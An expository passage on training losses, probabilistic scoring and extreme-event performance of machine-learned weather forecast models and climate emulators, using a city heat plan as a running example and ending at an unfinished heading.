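The paper's evidence on peak intensity comes from case studies of AIFS in six cities. Fourteen days ahead, AIFS matched the first hot days in Islamabad in 2022 and several hot nights in Georgetown in 2024, but fell short of the peaks in Vancouver in 2021 and London in 2022. In most cases it underestimated the extremes.

These were single forecasts at a range where forecasters normally use ensembles, and the AIFS version was older than the operational ones. The results are therefore better evidence about how training on squared error affects forecasts than about the forecasts ECMWF issues today.

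### Making a single forecast sharper

One remedy is to change the loss so that weakening a storm no longer pays. Subich and colleagues split the squared error by wavelength. Let a and b be the amplitudes of the forecast pattern and the real pattern at one wavelength, and let c measure how well the two line up, with 1 for a perfect match. Squared error at that wavelength is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

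The first term penalises a pattern of the wrong strength, and the second penalises a pattern in the wrong place. But a model can also shrink the second term by reducing a, the amplitude of its forecast. Subich and colleagues prevent this by replacing ab with the larger of a² and b², where b is the real amplitude. Making the forecast too weak then no longer reduces the second term, so the best amplitude is the real one, even when the position is uncertain.

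Briefly retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. The reported effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures use different definitions, because the original model has too little variation at small scales and the new one has slightly too much, but the improvement is clearly large. Measured against the analysis the model learned from, the retrained model no longer made tropical cyclones too weak, and its errors in storm position did not change. Surface wind extremes also became more realistic. Surface temperature extremes were already realistic in the original model, so a city worried about heat would gain less than one worried about hurricanes. The loss in NOAA's upgraded AIGFS also compares patterns by scale.

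A sharp forecast for Thursday might be 36°C or 44°C. Both are at least possible temperatures, but the city still needs an ensemble to learn that the chance of danger is 20%.

### Training for a whole distribution

*Diffusion models* produce ensembles by learning to remove noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to the real weather six or twelve hours ahead and trains a network to recover the original from the noisy version and the current weather. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Each random start gives a different ensemble member.

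Most of these diffusion models are trained to remove noise using squared error, yet their forecasts stay sharp. This is because the network averages at each step only over futures that fit the partly denoised forecast, and few such futures remain by the last steps. The drawback is that each forecast requires many passes through the network.

The other main approach uses the CRPS, which takes a single pass per forecast step. For a forecast distribution and an outcome y,

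CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, so it gives credit for spread. Without it, the best strategy would be to put every ensemble member at the median.

A forecast with the correct probabilities for Thursday gives 36°C a probability of 0.8 and 44°C a probability of 0.2. Two independent draws from it differ by 8 degrees with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the second term of the CRPS is ½ × 0.32 × 8 = 1.28. If the temperature is 36°C, the first term is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and the CRPS is 1.6 − 1.28 = 0.32. If it is 44°C, the first term is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and the CRPS is 5.12. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 5.12 = 1.28. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the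 CRPS is the absolute error.

| Forecast for Thursday | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS | What the city does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.6°C | 10.2 | 2.56 | Stays idle | 2 |
| 36°C | 12.8 | 1.60 | Stays idle | 2 |
| 44°C | 51.2 | 6.40 | Activates the plan | 1 |
| 20% chance of 44°C, 80% of 36°C | – | 1.28 | Activates the plan | 1 |

The correct distribution has a lower expected CRPS than any other. This makes the CRPS a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome.

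*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF trained a model this way. For each date in the archive, two or four copies of the network start from the same weather, each with different random noise, and the loss compares this ensemble with what happened. The ordinary CRPS gives a small ensemble slightly too little credit for its spread, so the developers mostly use a corrected version, the *fair* CRPS. But under the fair CRPS, if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the last one can take any value without changing the score, so the developers mix in 5% of the ordinary CRPS.

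In Lang and colleagues' maps, the squared-error version of AIFS has visibly lost small-scale detail by day 10, while the CRPS version's ensemble members have not. The CRPS version beat the physics-based IFS ensemble for most variables up to about two weeks ahead. Developers can also add denoising tasks to CRPS training, as *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) does, and still produce each member in one step.

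### Several places at once

Suppose two neighbouring cities each have a 20% chance of dangerous heat and share an ambulance reserve large enough for only one city. If the heat always strikes both cities together, the reserve will be too small 20% of the time. If the risks are independent, it will be too small 4% of the time, and if the heat never strikes both, it will always be enough. An ensemble could represent any of these situations while giving each city the same 20% chance of dangerous heat.

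Calculating the CRPS for each city and then averaging gives all three ensembles the same score, whatever the weather turns out to be, because the score depends only on the forecast distribution at each place and not on how the places vary together. The same problem arises with combinations of variables. Heat, for example, is most dangerous when humidity is also high. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that ensembles trained this way can be accurate at every point and still be inconsistent as a whole.

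Training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) at each location separately does not penalise a model for misrepresenting how weather at different locations varies together, but in practice such training often works better than this suggests. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's FGN model, trained this way, still captures that joint variation. FGN's design probably helps, because it feeds the same random numbers to the network at every location. Each draw therefore changes the whole map in a coordinated way, which may make it hard for the network to produce the wrong joint behaviour.

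In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained twelve small models with different losses. The ordinary CRPS left small-scale variation poorly controlled, and so did the *energy score*, which replaces the pointwise distance |X − y| with a distance between whole maps and should in theory penalise wrong joint behaviour. Losses that separate each map into coarse and fine patterns and score each scale separately gave much more realistic fields. The weights given to each scale mattered at least as much as the type of score. The models were coarse and trained only briefly, so larger ones might behave differently, but ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble already uses a loss of this kind.

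The choice of score also affects whether anyone notices a problem. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. At every range, its forecasts were better than random draws from past years by the CRPS but worse by the *variogram score*, which is based on the differences between pairs of gauges. The fault had little effect on the energy score.

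They did not train their model on the CRPS, so the CRPS can't have caused the failure, but testing the model with the CRPS alone would have missed the failure. More data may not help. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, Howard and Barnes found that the gap between the two scores at the shortest range persisted with up to 170 years of training data. An ensemble that used the true equations had a much smaller gap. It is uncertain whether this carries over to large weather models, since both of their networks were small.

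### Counting hospital admissions

Epidemic forecasting hubs ask each team for a median and a set of prediction intervals. They score these with the *weighted interval score* (WIS), an approximation of the CRPS. For a median m, K intervals and an outcome y,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½)

ISₖ = width of interval k + (2/αₖ) × distance from y to the interval

where interval k should contain the outcome with probability 1 − αₖ, and the distance is zero if y lies inside. Wide intervals cost something every week, and narrow ones cost a lot when they miss.

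Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 admissions and an 80% interval (α = 0.2) from 60 to 160. If 120 people are admitted, the interval score is the interval's width, 100, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is (10 + 10)/1.5 = 13.3. If 200 people are admitted, the outcome is 40 above the interval, so the interval score is 100 + 10 × 40 = 500 and the WIS is (50 + 50)/1.5 = 66.7.

Scores on raw counts depend mostly on large places and epidemic peaks. A forecast of 10,000 admissions when 12,000 occur is off by 2,000, and a forecast of 10 when 20 occur is off by 10. If forecasters first take the natural logarithm of each count (adding 1 to avoid the logarithm of zero), the errors become 0.18 and 0.65, so the second error is now the larger. The log scale also penalizes forecasts of half and double the true count almost equally. When 100 people are admitted, forecasts of 50 and 200 have raw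 errors of 50 and 100, but log errors of 0.68 and 0.69.

Scoring forecasts on the logarithms of counts suits an agency that wants to know how fast an epidemic is growing, while a hospital system that has to find beds needs raw counts. The correct distribution has the best expected weighted interval score (WIS) on either scale. But with squared error, taking logs changes which quantity the model learns to predict. If 10 and 1,000 admissions are equally likely, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 505 on raw counts but 100 on logarithms, after converting back to admissions. A hospital that took 100 as average demand would have far too few beds.

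A good score for each model doesn't guarantee a good ensemble. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) notes that the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble of 28 models had 66% of the error of a naive forecast between April 2020 and November 2021, while the best single model had 67%. This is probably because the models tended to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Among models that forecast cases, the average correlation between errors was about 0.6.

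If N equally good, unbiased models have errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√[(1 + (N − 1)r)/N]

Averaging 28 models reduces the error to 0.19 times that of a single model if their errors are independent, and to 0.78 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Dudley and Eisenberg overstate the benefit in the independent case because they divide the error by 28 instead of √28. The hub's ensemble had 24% less error than its median model, close to the 22% that a correlation of 0.6 implies.

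The most accurate new model may be the wrong one to add to an ensemble. Suppose the current ensemble has a typical error of 1. One candidate has a typical error of 0.95, and its errors have a correlation of 0.95 with the ensemble's. Another has a typical error of 1.2, but its errors are independent of the ensemble's. Averaging the ensemble equally with the first candidate gives an error of 0.96, while averaging it with the second gives 0.78. A team that trains its model only for that model's own accuracy has no reason to build the second one. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest adding a penalty to the training loss for errors that resemble the ensemble's. They also suggest giving more weight to errors that would change a public health decision.

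### Training on the cost of a decision

The table's 44°C forecast for Thursday is the least accurate of the four, but it leads the city to the right decision. In *What Is a Good Forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement, *quality* is agreement between forecasts and what happens, and *value* is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions. A forecaster who believes the chance of 44°C is 20%, but announces 44°C to make sure the city acts, gives up consistency and quality to provide value to one user. The same forecast would lead the power company to take precautions it didn't need.

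A learned model has no private judgement for its forecast to match, so the closest equivalent of consistency is that the published number matches the model's distribution and is the quantity users take it to be. A newspaper that prints the ensemble average as "Thursday's high" can fail this test even if the ensemble is excellent.

Even probability forecasts of equal quality can differ in value. If the true chance of 44°C is 20%, forecasts of 5% and 35% have the same expected CRPS, 1.46. The city activates the plan at a cost of 1 if the forecast is 35%, but if the forecast is 5% it does nothing and faces an expected cost of 2.

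The city could therefore train a model directly on its own costs, which are 1 whenever it activates the plan, 10 whenever dangerous heat arrives without the plan active, and 0 otherwise. Training would then use the model's limited capacity mainly to distinguish days just above a 10% risk from days just below it. Confusing a 30% risk with a 60% risk would not increase the loss. For one user with stable costs and enough data, this could produce better decisions than a model with a better CRPS.

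Training a model directly on the cost of decisions is difficult in practice. The cost jumps when the decision changes and is flat everywhere else, so small adjustments to the network usually don't affect it and give training no direction to follow. Developers have to substitute a smoother loss. The model also learns little from ordinary days, and dangerous days are rare. If higher overtime pay raises the cost of activation to 2, the threshold moves to 20% and the city has to retrain the model.

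A further problem with a public forecast is that its users have different costs. Imagine many users who would each lose 1 if an event caught them unprepared, with costs of protection spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user pays for protection when the forecast probability q is above their own cost c. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with c below q has paid unnecessarily, and the waste averaged over all users is q²/2. If it does happen, everyone with c above q has lost 1 when they could have paid c, and the average waste is (1 − q)²/2. Both cases fit the formula (q − o)²/2, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

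The CRPS adds up (q − o)² over every possible temperature threshold. For Thursday, all thresholds between 36°C and 44°C have a forecast probability of 0.2. If the day is mild, they contribute 8 × 0.2² = 0.32, the same as before. The CRPS is therefore a decision loss for a hypothetical public whose cost-loss ratios and temperature triggers are spread evenly over the whole range. Actual heat plans tend to have low cost-loss ratios and high triggers, so the CRPS gives them little weight.

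Developers can emphasize some outcomes in the training loss without rewarding a model for misstating their probabilities. A *threshold-weighted* CRPS can give extra weight to temperatures above 38°C, for example, and the correct distribution still has the best expected score. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) extends the idea to events that involve several variables or places. The weights make a difference only because real models cannot learn the correct distribution exactly. Extra weight on heat may therefore make a model less accurate about frost, which matters more to fruit growers. A weather service that serves both cities and fruit growers has to decide how much weight to give heat and frost. A city that wants more emphasis on heat can train a small model of its own to adjust the public forecast.

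## Weather models outside the conditions they were trained on

A learned weather model produces a forecast for any input, however unlike its training data. If it fails during an unprecedented heatwave, it will more likely forecast an ordinary hot day than an obviously impossible temperature such as 90°C. A city using that forecast to decide whether to activate its heat plan will have no reason to doubt it.

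Average scores hide the problem too, because ordinary days dominate them. Suppose a city replaces a model whose root mean square error (RMSE) is 2.0°C on every kind of day. The new model's error is 1.9°C on 99% of days and 4.0°C on the 1% with dangerous heat. Its overall error is

√(0.99 × 1.9² + 0.01 × 4.0²) ≈ 1.93

The new model has a better overall score than the old one, even though its error has doubled on the days the heat plan is meant for. The error on those days could rise to about 6.5°C before the new model's overall score became worse than the old model's.

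### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Real storms differ from earlier ones in many ways at once, so a single bad forecast rarely shows that the model failed because the storm was unfamiliar. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records. The researchers turned the strongest tropical cyclones into artificial gray swans by removing them from the training data and retraining FourCastNet, an early Nvidia weather model.

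Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed from their training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they made a second dataset by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They trained five models on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

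The comparison version forecast these storms fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. In the version trained without strong storms, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When that version started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

Such a failure gives little warning, as forecasts of Hurricane Lee show. Lee's winds rose by about 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Sun and colleagues ran each of the five copies from 51 slightly different starting states. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms kept Lee's central pressure above 980 hPa for five days. An official looking at the spread of these forecasts would have seen strong agreement on a moderate storm.

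The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. Without the full training data, FourCastNet was still about as accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare, so a model can forecast where a storm will go and still be badly wrong about its strength.

Two more versions were trained without strong tropical cyclones from one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both forecast Category 5 storms in that basin much better than the version trained without any strong tropical cyclones, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as with the full data. Strong storms from outside the tropics did not help in the same way. Every version's training data included many of them, with pressures just as low, but they draw their energy from temperature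 contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Training on equally low pressures was therefore not enough without examples of strong tropical cyclones.

FourCastNet needed the least computing to retrain of the leading models, but the experiment still required 25 training runs of about a week each. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but nobody has repeated the test on the newest ones.

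### Rain in Dubai

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, the storm's heaviest 12-hour rainfall, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city, was 60 mm. The previous maximum for that square in the years covered by the models' training data was 33 mm.

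Five days before the Dubai storm, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast peak rainfall of more than 50 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations. The models may have learned from weaker storms near Dubai and correctly extended the pattern to a stronger one (*extrapolation*), or they may have learned from equally strong storms of the same type in other parts of the world (*translocation*).

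The evidence favours translocation. Storms with similar dynamics and at least as much rain occur many times in the training data elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N. Sun and colleagues also found that, even in a single six-hour step, inputs from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific can affect the forecast of rain at Dubai, so the networks can at least use distant information. Fine-tuning experiments also supported translocation, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation. This is a weaker test than the cyclone experiment because the team did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have cost too much.

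Learned models don't always transfer what they learn in one region to another. FuXi, a model from China that also learned from ERA5, got the timing and location right but forecast a rainfall peak below the old local maximum of 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai event quite accurately, so the event doesn't show that learned models have an advantage in such cases.

A record temperature for the city with the heat plan may therefore not be new to the model. If similar weather has brought 44°C to other cities, a global model has examples to learn from. The city is in more danger if the only 44°C days in the training data come from deserts, where heat builds up differently.

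### Forecasts from an earlier climate

A warming climate can also move everyday weather away from the training data, even without an extraordinary event. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes (2025) compared December-to-February land temperatures from three models with ERA5: a later version of FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and a version of the climate emulator ACE2 trained on ERA5. They started ACE2 in 1940 and left it to run for decades.

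| Model | Midpoint of training data | Period tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1997 | 2020–2025 | −0.35°C at 2 days, −0.45°C at 9 days |
| Pangu-Weather | 1998 | 2020–2025 | −0.26°C at 2 days, −0.07°C at 9 days |
| ACE2 | About 1975 | 1996–2010 | −0.35°C |

All three models predicted temperatures that were too cold. The predictions resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States that of 20 to 30 years earlier. ACE2's bias is the most surprising because the model receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, and its training data included most of the years from 2011 to 2022, with examples from both before and after the test period. Its winters were still too cold, most of all in the regions that have warmed fastest.

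The hottest tenth of FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts was 0.91°C too cold, while the coldest tenth was about right. Landsberg and Barnes suggest this is because the training data contain too little modern heat. But blurring could produce a similar pattern if it pulled both ends of the distribution about 0.45°C towards the middle and the whole distribution was also 0.45°C too cold. The hot end would then be 0.9°C too cold and the cold end would be right.

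Some of the two weather models' error may also come from a difference between datasets, because the forecasts started from the US weather service's analyses but Landsberg and Barnes checked them against ERA5. Pangu-Weather's error shrank between day 2 and day 9, whereas a steady pull towards an older climate should have made it grow.

Errors of this size are small compared with the typical error of a ten-day forecast, but they are all in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts doesn't remove them. If summer forecasts had a similar cold bias on hot days, the sixth-hottest member of an ensemble would forecast 39.6°C when it should forecast 40.5°C, and the city would not activate its heat plan.

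### Record-breaking weather around the world

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues ran the first systematic global test of weather models on record-breaking extremes in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record. The test covered every land cell outside Antarctica at two times each day.

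In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in thousands of cells on several days, so these are not all separate events. Heat records were still fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 179 million cases that year, so they had almost no effect on the average score.

The study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Over all cases in 2020, the learned models mostly had lower errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors than every learned model at nearly all forecast ranges, and the gap was widest at short range. The 2018 results, which did not include FuXi, showed the same pattern.

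The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record, while the error of HRES stayed nearly constant. The learned models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the old extreme. They also forecast too few records, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short range.

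The learned models also tended to get the same events wrong, perhaps because they share training data, so their agreement that a day will be mild is weaker evidence than it looks.

All of these models date from 2022 and 2023, and each produces a single forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A forecaster who predicted 44°C every day of the summer would have no error on the days that reached 44°C. A score that covered only those days would rank this forecaster first, because it would leave out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, and it affects any test that selects cases by how extreme the outcome was.

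Zhang and colleagues checked for it in several ways. They reported errors over all cases, where no model seemed to benefit from exaggerating extremes. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that came true, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. They then shifted each model's forecasts up and down so that it forecast records more or less often, and HRES had the better trade-off between precision and recall throughout. Lastly, they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping only those where HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES again had the lower error, though on a much smaller sample.

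*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) argue that selection also penalises a forecast of the average. In the earlier example of a Thursday with a 20% chance of 44°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, the correct mean forecast is 37.6°C, which is 6.4°C too low if 44°C comes. The shortfall also grows with the margin. Among days with a correct mean of 38°C, the forecast is 2°C too low on those that reach 40°C and 4°C too low on those that reach 42°C. A perfect forecast of the mean would therefore appear to have a soft cap.

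This is a good reason not to treat the growing error as proof that learned models can't extrapolate, but it doesn't explain why HRES did better. A simulator that forecast 44°C on a random fifth of such Thursdays and 36°C on the rest would also have an average forecast of 37.6°C on the days that reach 44°C, but its RMSE would be 7.2°C, which is worse than 6.4°C. To do better, HRES must have had better information about the record days, tended to forecast extremes, or been scored in a way that favoured it.

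Some evidence supports each of these. Wessel and colleagues found that for heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. HRES's finer grid may have given it better information than the ensemble had, or HRES may simply have forecast warmer temperatures in general.

The choice of reference data also made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had scored the ordinary learned models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the learned models had lower errors against ERA5, while HRES had lower errors against ECMWF's analysis. Zhang and colleagues had also included a test with a common reference,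 but it used only ECMWF's analysis, which favours HRES.

For wind records, HRES had lower errors with either reference. The original finding is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Ensembles on record heat

Comparing ensembles avoids part of this problem, because an ensemble can give a record a 20% chance without forecasting it as the most likely outcome. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, FGN and the operational version of GenCast (a diffusion model from Google DeepMind), against ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The table shows how often a record temperature was higher than every ensemble member's forecast.

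| Ensemble | Records in ECMWF's analysis | Records at weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 50–52% |
| FGN | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| IFS, statistically corrected | 9–16% | – |

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some of these, since the table again covers only days that turned out extreme. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecast probability of a record for every day. Three days ahead, FGN scored 24% better than the raw IFS ensemble, GenCast 21% better, and the corrected IFS 14% better. So the correction eliminated most of the complete misses but closed only part of the gap with FGN and GenCast in probability forecasts.

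On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. A city that relied on the raw IFS probabilities could have missed the danger the day before.

The results also depend on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records by this study's definition and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, GenCast and FGN lost most of their advantage, and the IFS gave better record probabilities for midnight UTC. The learned models again did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where FGN was 10% to 19% better than the IFS and GenCast was 7% to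 16% better. The station comparison is probably the best evidence of the three, since neither model was trained directly on the station data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year, at a coarser resolution. They used a threshold-weighted CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold, with ERA5 as the reference. By day 10 their advantage was 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles beat the IFS at the record threshold, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse at two days.

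Fewer false alarms are useful to the heat plan, but missed hot days do the city far more harm, so it matters which days a model improves on. About 99% of FGN's improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from days when no record was set, because it gave a lower probability to extreme heat that didn't occur. On record days it was hardly better than the IFS. The other three ensembles improved on both kinds of day.

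*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes another comparison in which the ranking depended on users' costs. The single-forecast version of AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive relative to the loss, because it raised fewer false alarms. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap, because it predicted more of the extremes. The city might therefore prefer HRES and the power company AIFS, although the ranking also varied with location and between temperature and wind.

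Results from the newer ensembles have therefore largely removed the reason to think learned models must do worse than simulators on record heat. It is still unclear whether they can extrapolate, because many of these records were local and a global model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. The tests also cover only one year. In the coarser study, only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by two standard deviations of the yearly extremes, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave.

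### Cyclones in 2025

Results for tropical cyclone intensity are less favourable. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated learned ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For each storm, they measured the probability the ensemble assigned to the area around the storm's actual position.

In 2025, FGN did better than the IFS ensemble on this measure for about 90% of the 41 storms that had enough data, and the operational GenCast did better for 78%. On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, a research version of GenCast did better 68% of the time and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 did better 58% of the time. These scores use only the ensemble members in which the storm appears, which could make a model that often fails to produce the storm look better than it is. That doesn't seem to explain FGN's lead, because the storm appeared in 79% of its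 members on average, compared with 66% for the IFS.

FGN also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately than the IFS, but both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak wind speeds. The IFS's bias in peak wind speed stayed below 10%. An emergency manager could reasonably trust FGN more on where the storm will hit and the IFS more on how strong its winds will be.

The weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds by more than GenCast or FGN does. Their developers trained both models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analyses, which seems to have removed only part of the bias. A model that has learned this bias will underestimate winds in familiar hurricanes as well as unprecedented ones. Better training data could fix that without any improvement in extrapolation.

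### Simulated extremes and hybrid models

Developers can give rare events more weight in the training loss, but this helps only if the training data contain some. If they don't, someone has to supply examples. The cyclone experiment suggests this could work, because training on strong storms in one ocean improved forecasts of strong storms in another. But the examples in that experiment were reconstructions of real storms, and simulated ones may be less useful.

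Zhang and colleagues suggest training on simulations of other climates, or on record-breaking events produced by rerunning a simulator from slightly altered starting states. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that let them calculate how each detail of the starting state affects the outcome. They made small changes to that state until Hurricane Fiona of 2022 followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as training data, but a forecaster trained on them would partly be an emulator of the weather model that produced them and could inherit its errors.

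Learned models can sometimes produce events beyond their training range without such help. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall generator that its developers trained on data excluding the 96 most extreme storm periods, among them Hurricane Harvey. When they gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each excluded storm and asked for an extreme storm, it generated many in the excluded range of duration and intensity. But a warning also depends on how likely such a storm is, which generating plausible examples doesn't establish.

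Another common proposal is to add physical laws to the training loss. In real tropical cyclones, wind and pressure are closely balanced a short way above the surface. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this balance near the centre of a storm. The version trained on all the data broke it about as badly as the version trained without strong storms, but forecast Category 5 storms far better. Enforcing the balance might therefore make the forecasts more realistic without helping the model forecast unseen storms.

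*Hybrid* systems, which combine a learned model with a physics-based one, have more evidence behind them. Messori and colleagues found that they give some of the largest and most consistent improvements for extremes. In one approach, the learned model forecasts the large-scale flow and a simulator computes the local detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers ran a regional simulator inside a Pangu-Weather forecast instead of a forecast from the US GFS. This extended useful forecasts of where 400 mm of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5. One flood is weak evidence, but the approach uses each kind of model for what it does well.

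Many of the hybrid studies compare a corrected physics-based forecast only with the uncorrected one, so they don't show that a hybrid would beat the best learned ensemble. The corrected IFS did not beat that ensemble on record heat in 2022. Hybrids also require weather services to keep running their simulators, but so do most of the learned models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* points out that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, so will the training data, starting states and benchmarks that learned models rely on.

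## Climate emulators in climates that have never been observed

The city with the heat plan finds out within two weeks whether a heat forecast was right, and the weather service can correct a faulty model before the next summer. But if the city has to decide how many permanent cooling centres to build, it needs a projection of how hot its summers will be in the 2060s, and it will have lived with its decision for decades before anyone can check that projection. Most climate projections will never be checked, because each one assumes a particular path of emissions and the world will follow only one.

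Unfamiliar conditions are also normal for a climate emulator, whereas a weather model encounters them on only a few days a year. In a simulation of the 2060s under high emissions, every day is unfamiliar because the air contains more carbon dioxide than in any year of the observational record.

### Emulating statistics or emulating weather

Some climate emulators predict climate statistics without simulating the weather. They take in a path of emissions, or the global temperature that results from it, and return statistics such as each region's average temperature and rainfall in each year. Others, such as ACE2 from the Allen Institute for AI, simulate the weather in six-hour steps, as AIFS does, but continue for decades. Researchers then calculate the climate statistics from the simulated weather.

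*ACE2-SOM* (Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Mapping emissions to statistics needs less computing and less training data, and it can be quite accurate for regional average temperatures. But the city can't use an emulator of yearly averages to predict how long its heatwaves will last. For that it can use an emulator that steps the weather forward, because heatwaves occur in the output.

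Emulators that step forward in time are trained on forecasts of hours but used to simulate decades. ACE2's loss covers only the next 12 hours. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, it warms by about 0.00003°C in 12 hours, so the trend contributes almost nothing to the loss. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a more accurate response to greenhouse gases.

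ACE2 also needs sea surface temperatures as input, and these already contain much of the warming. A newer emulator, SamudrACE, couples ACE2 to a learned ocean model and can run without that input. However, according to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), SamudrACE was trained on a simulation with constant pre-industrial conditions, so its training data contained no greenhouse warming.

### The perfect-model test

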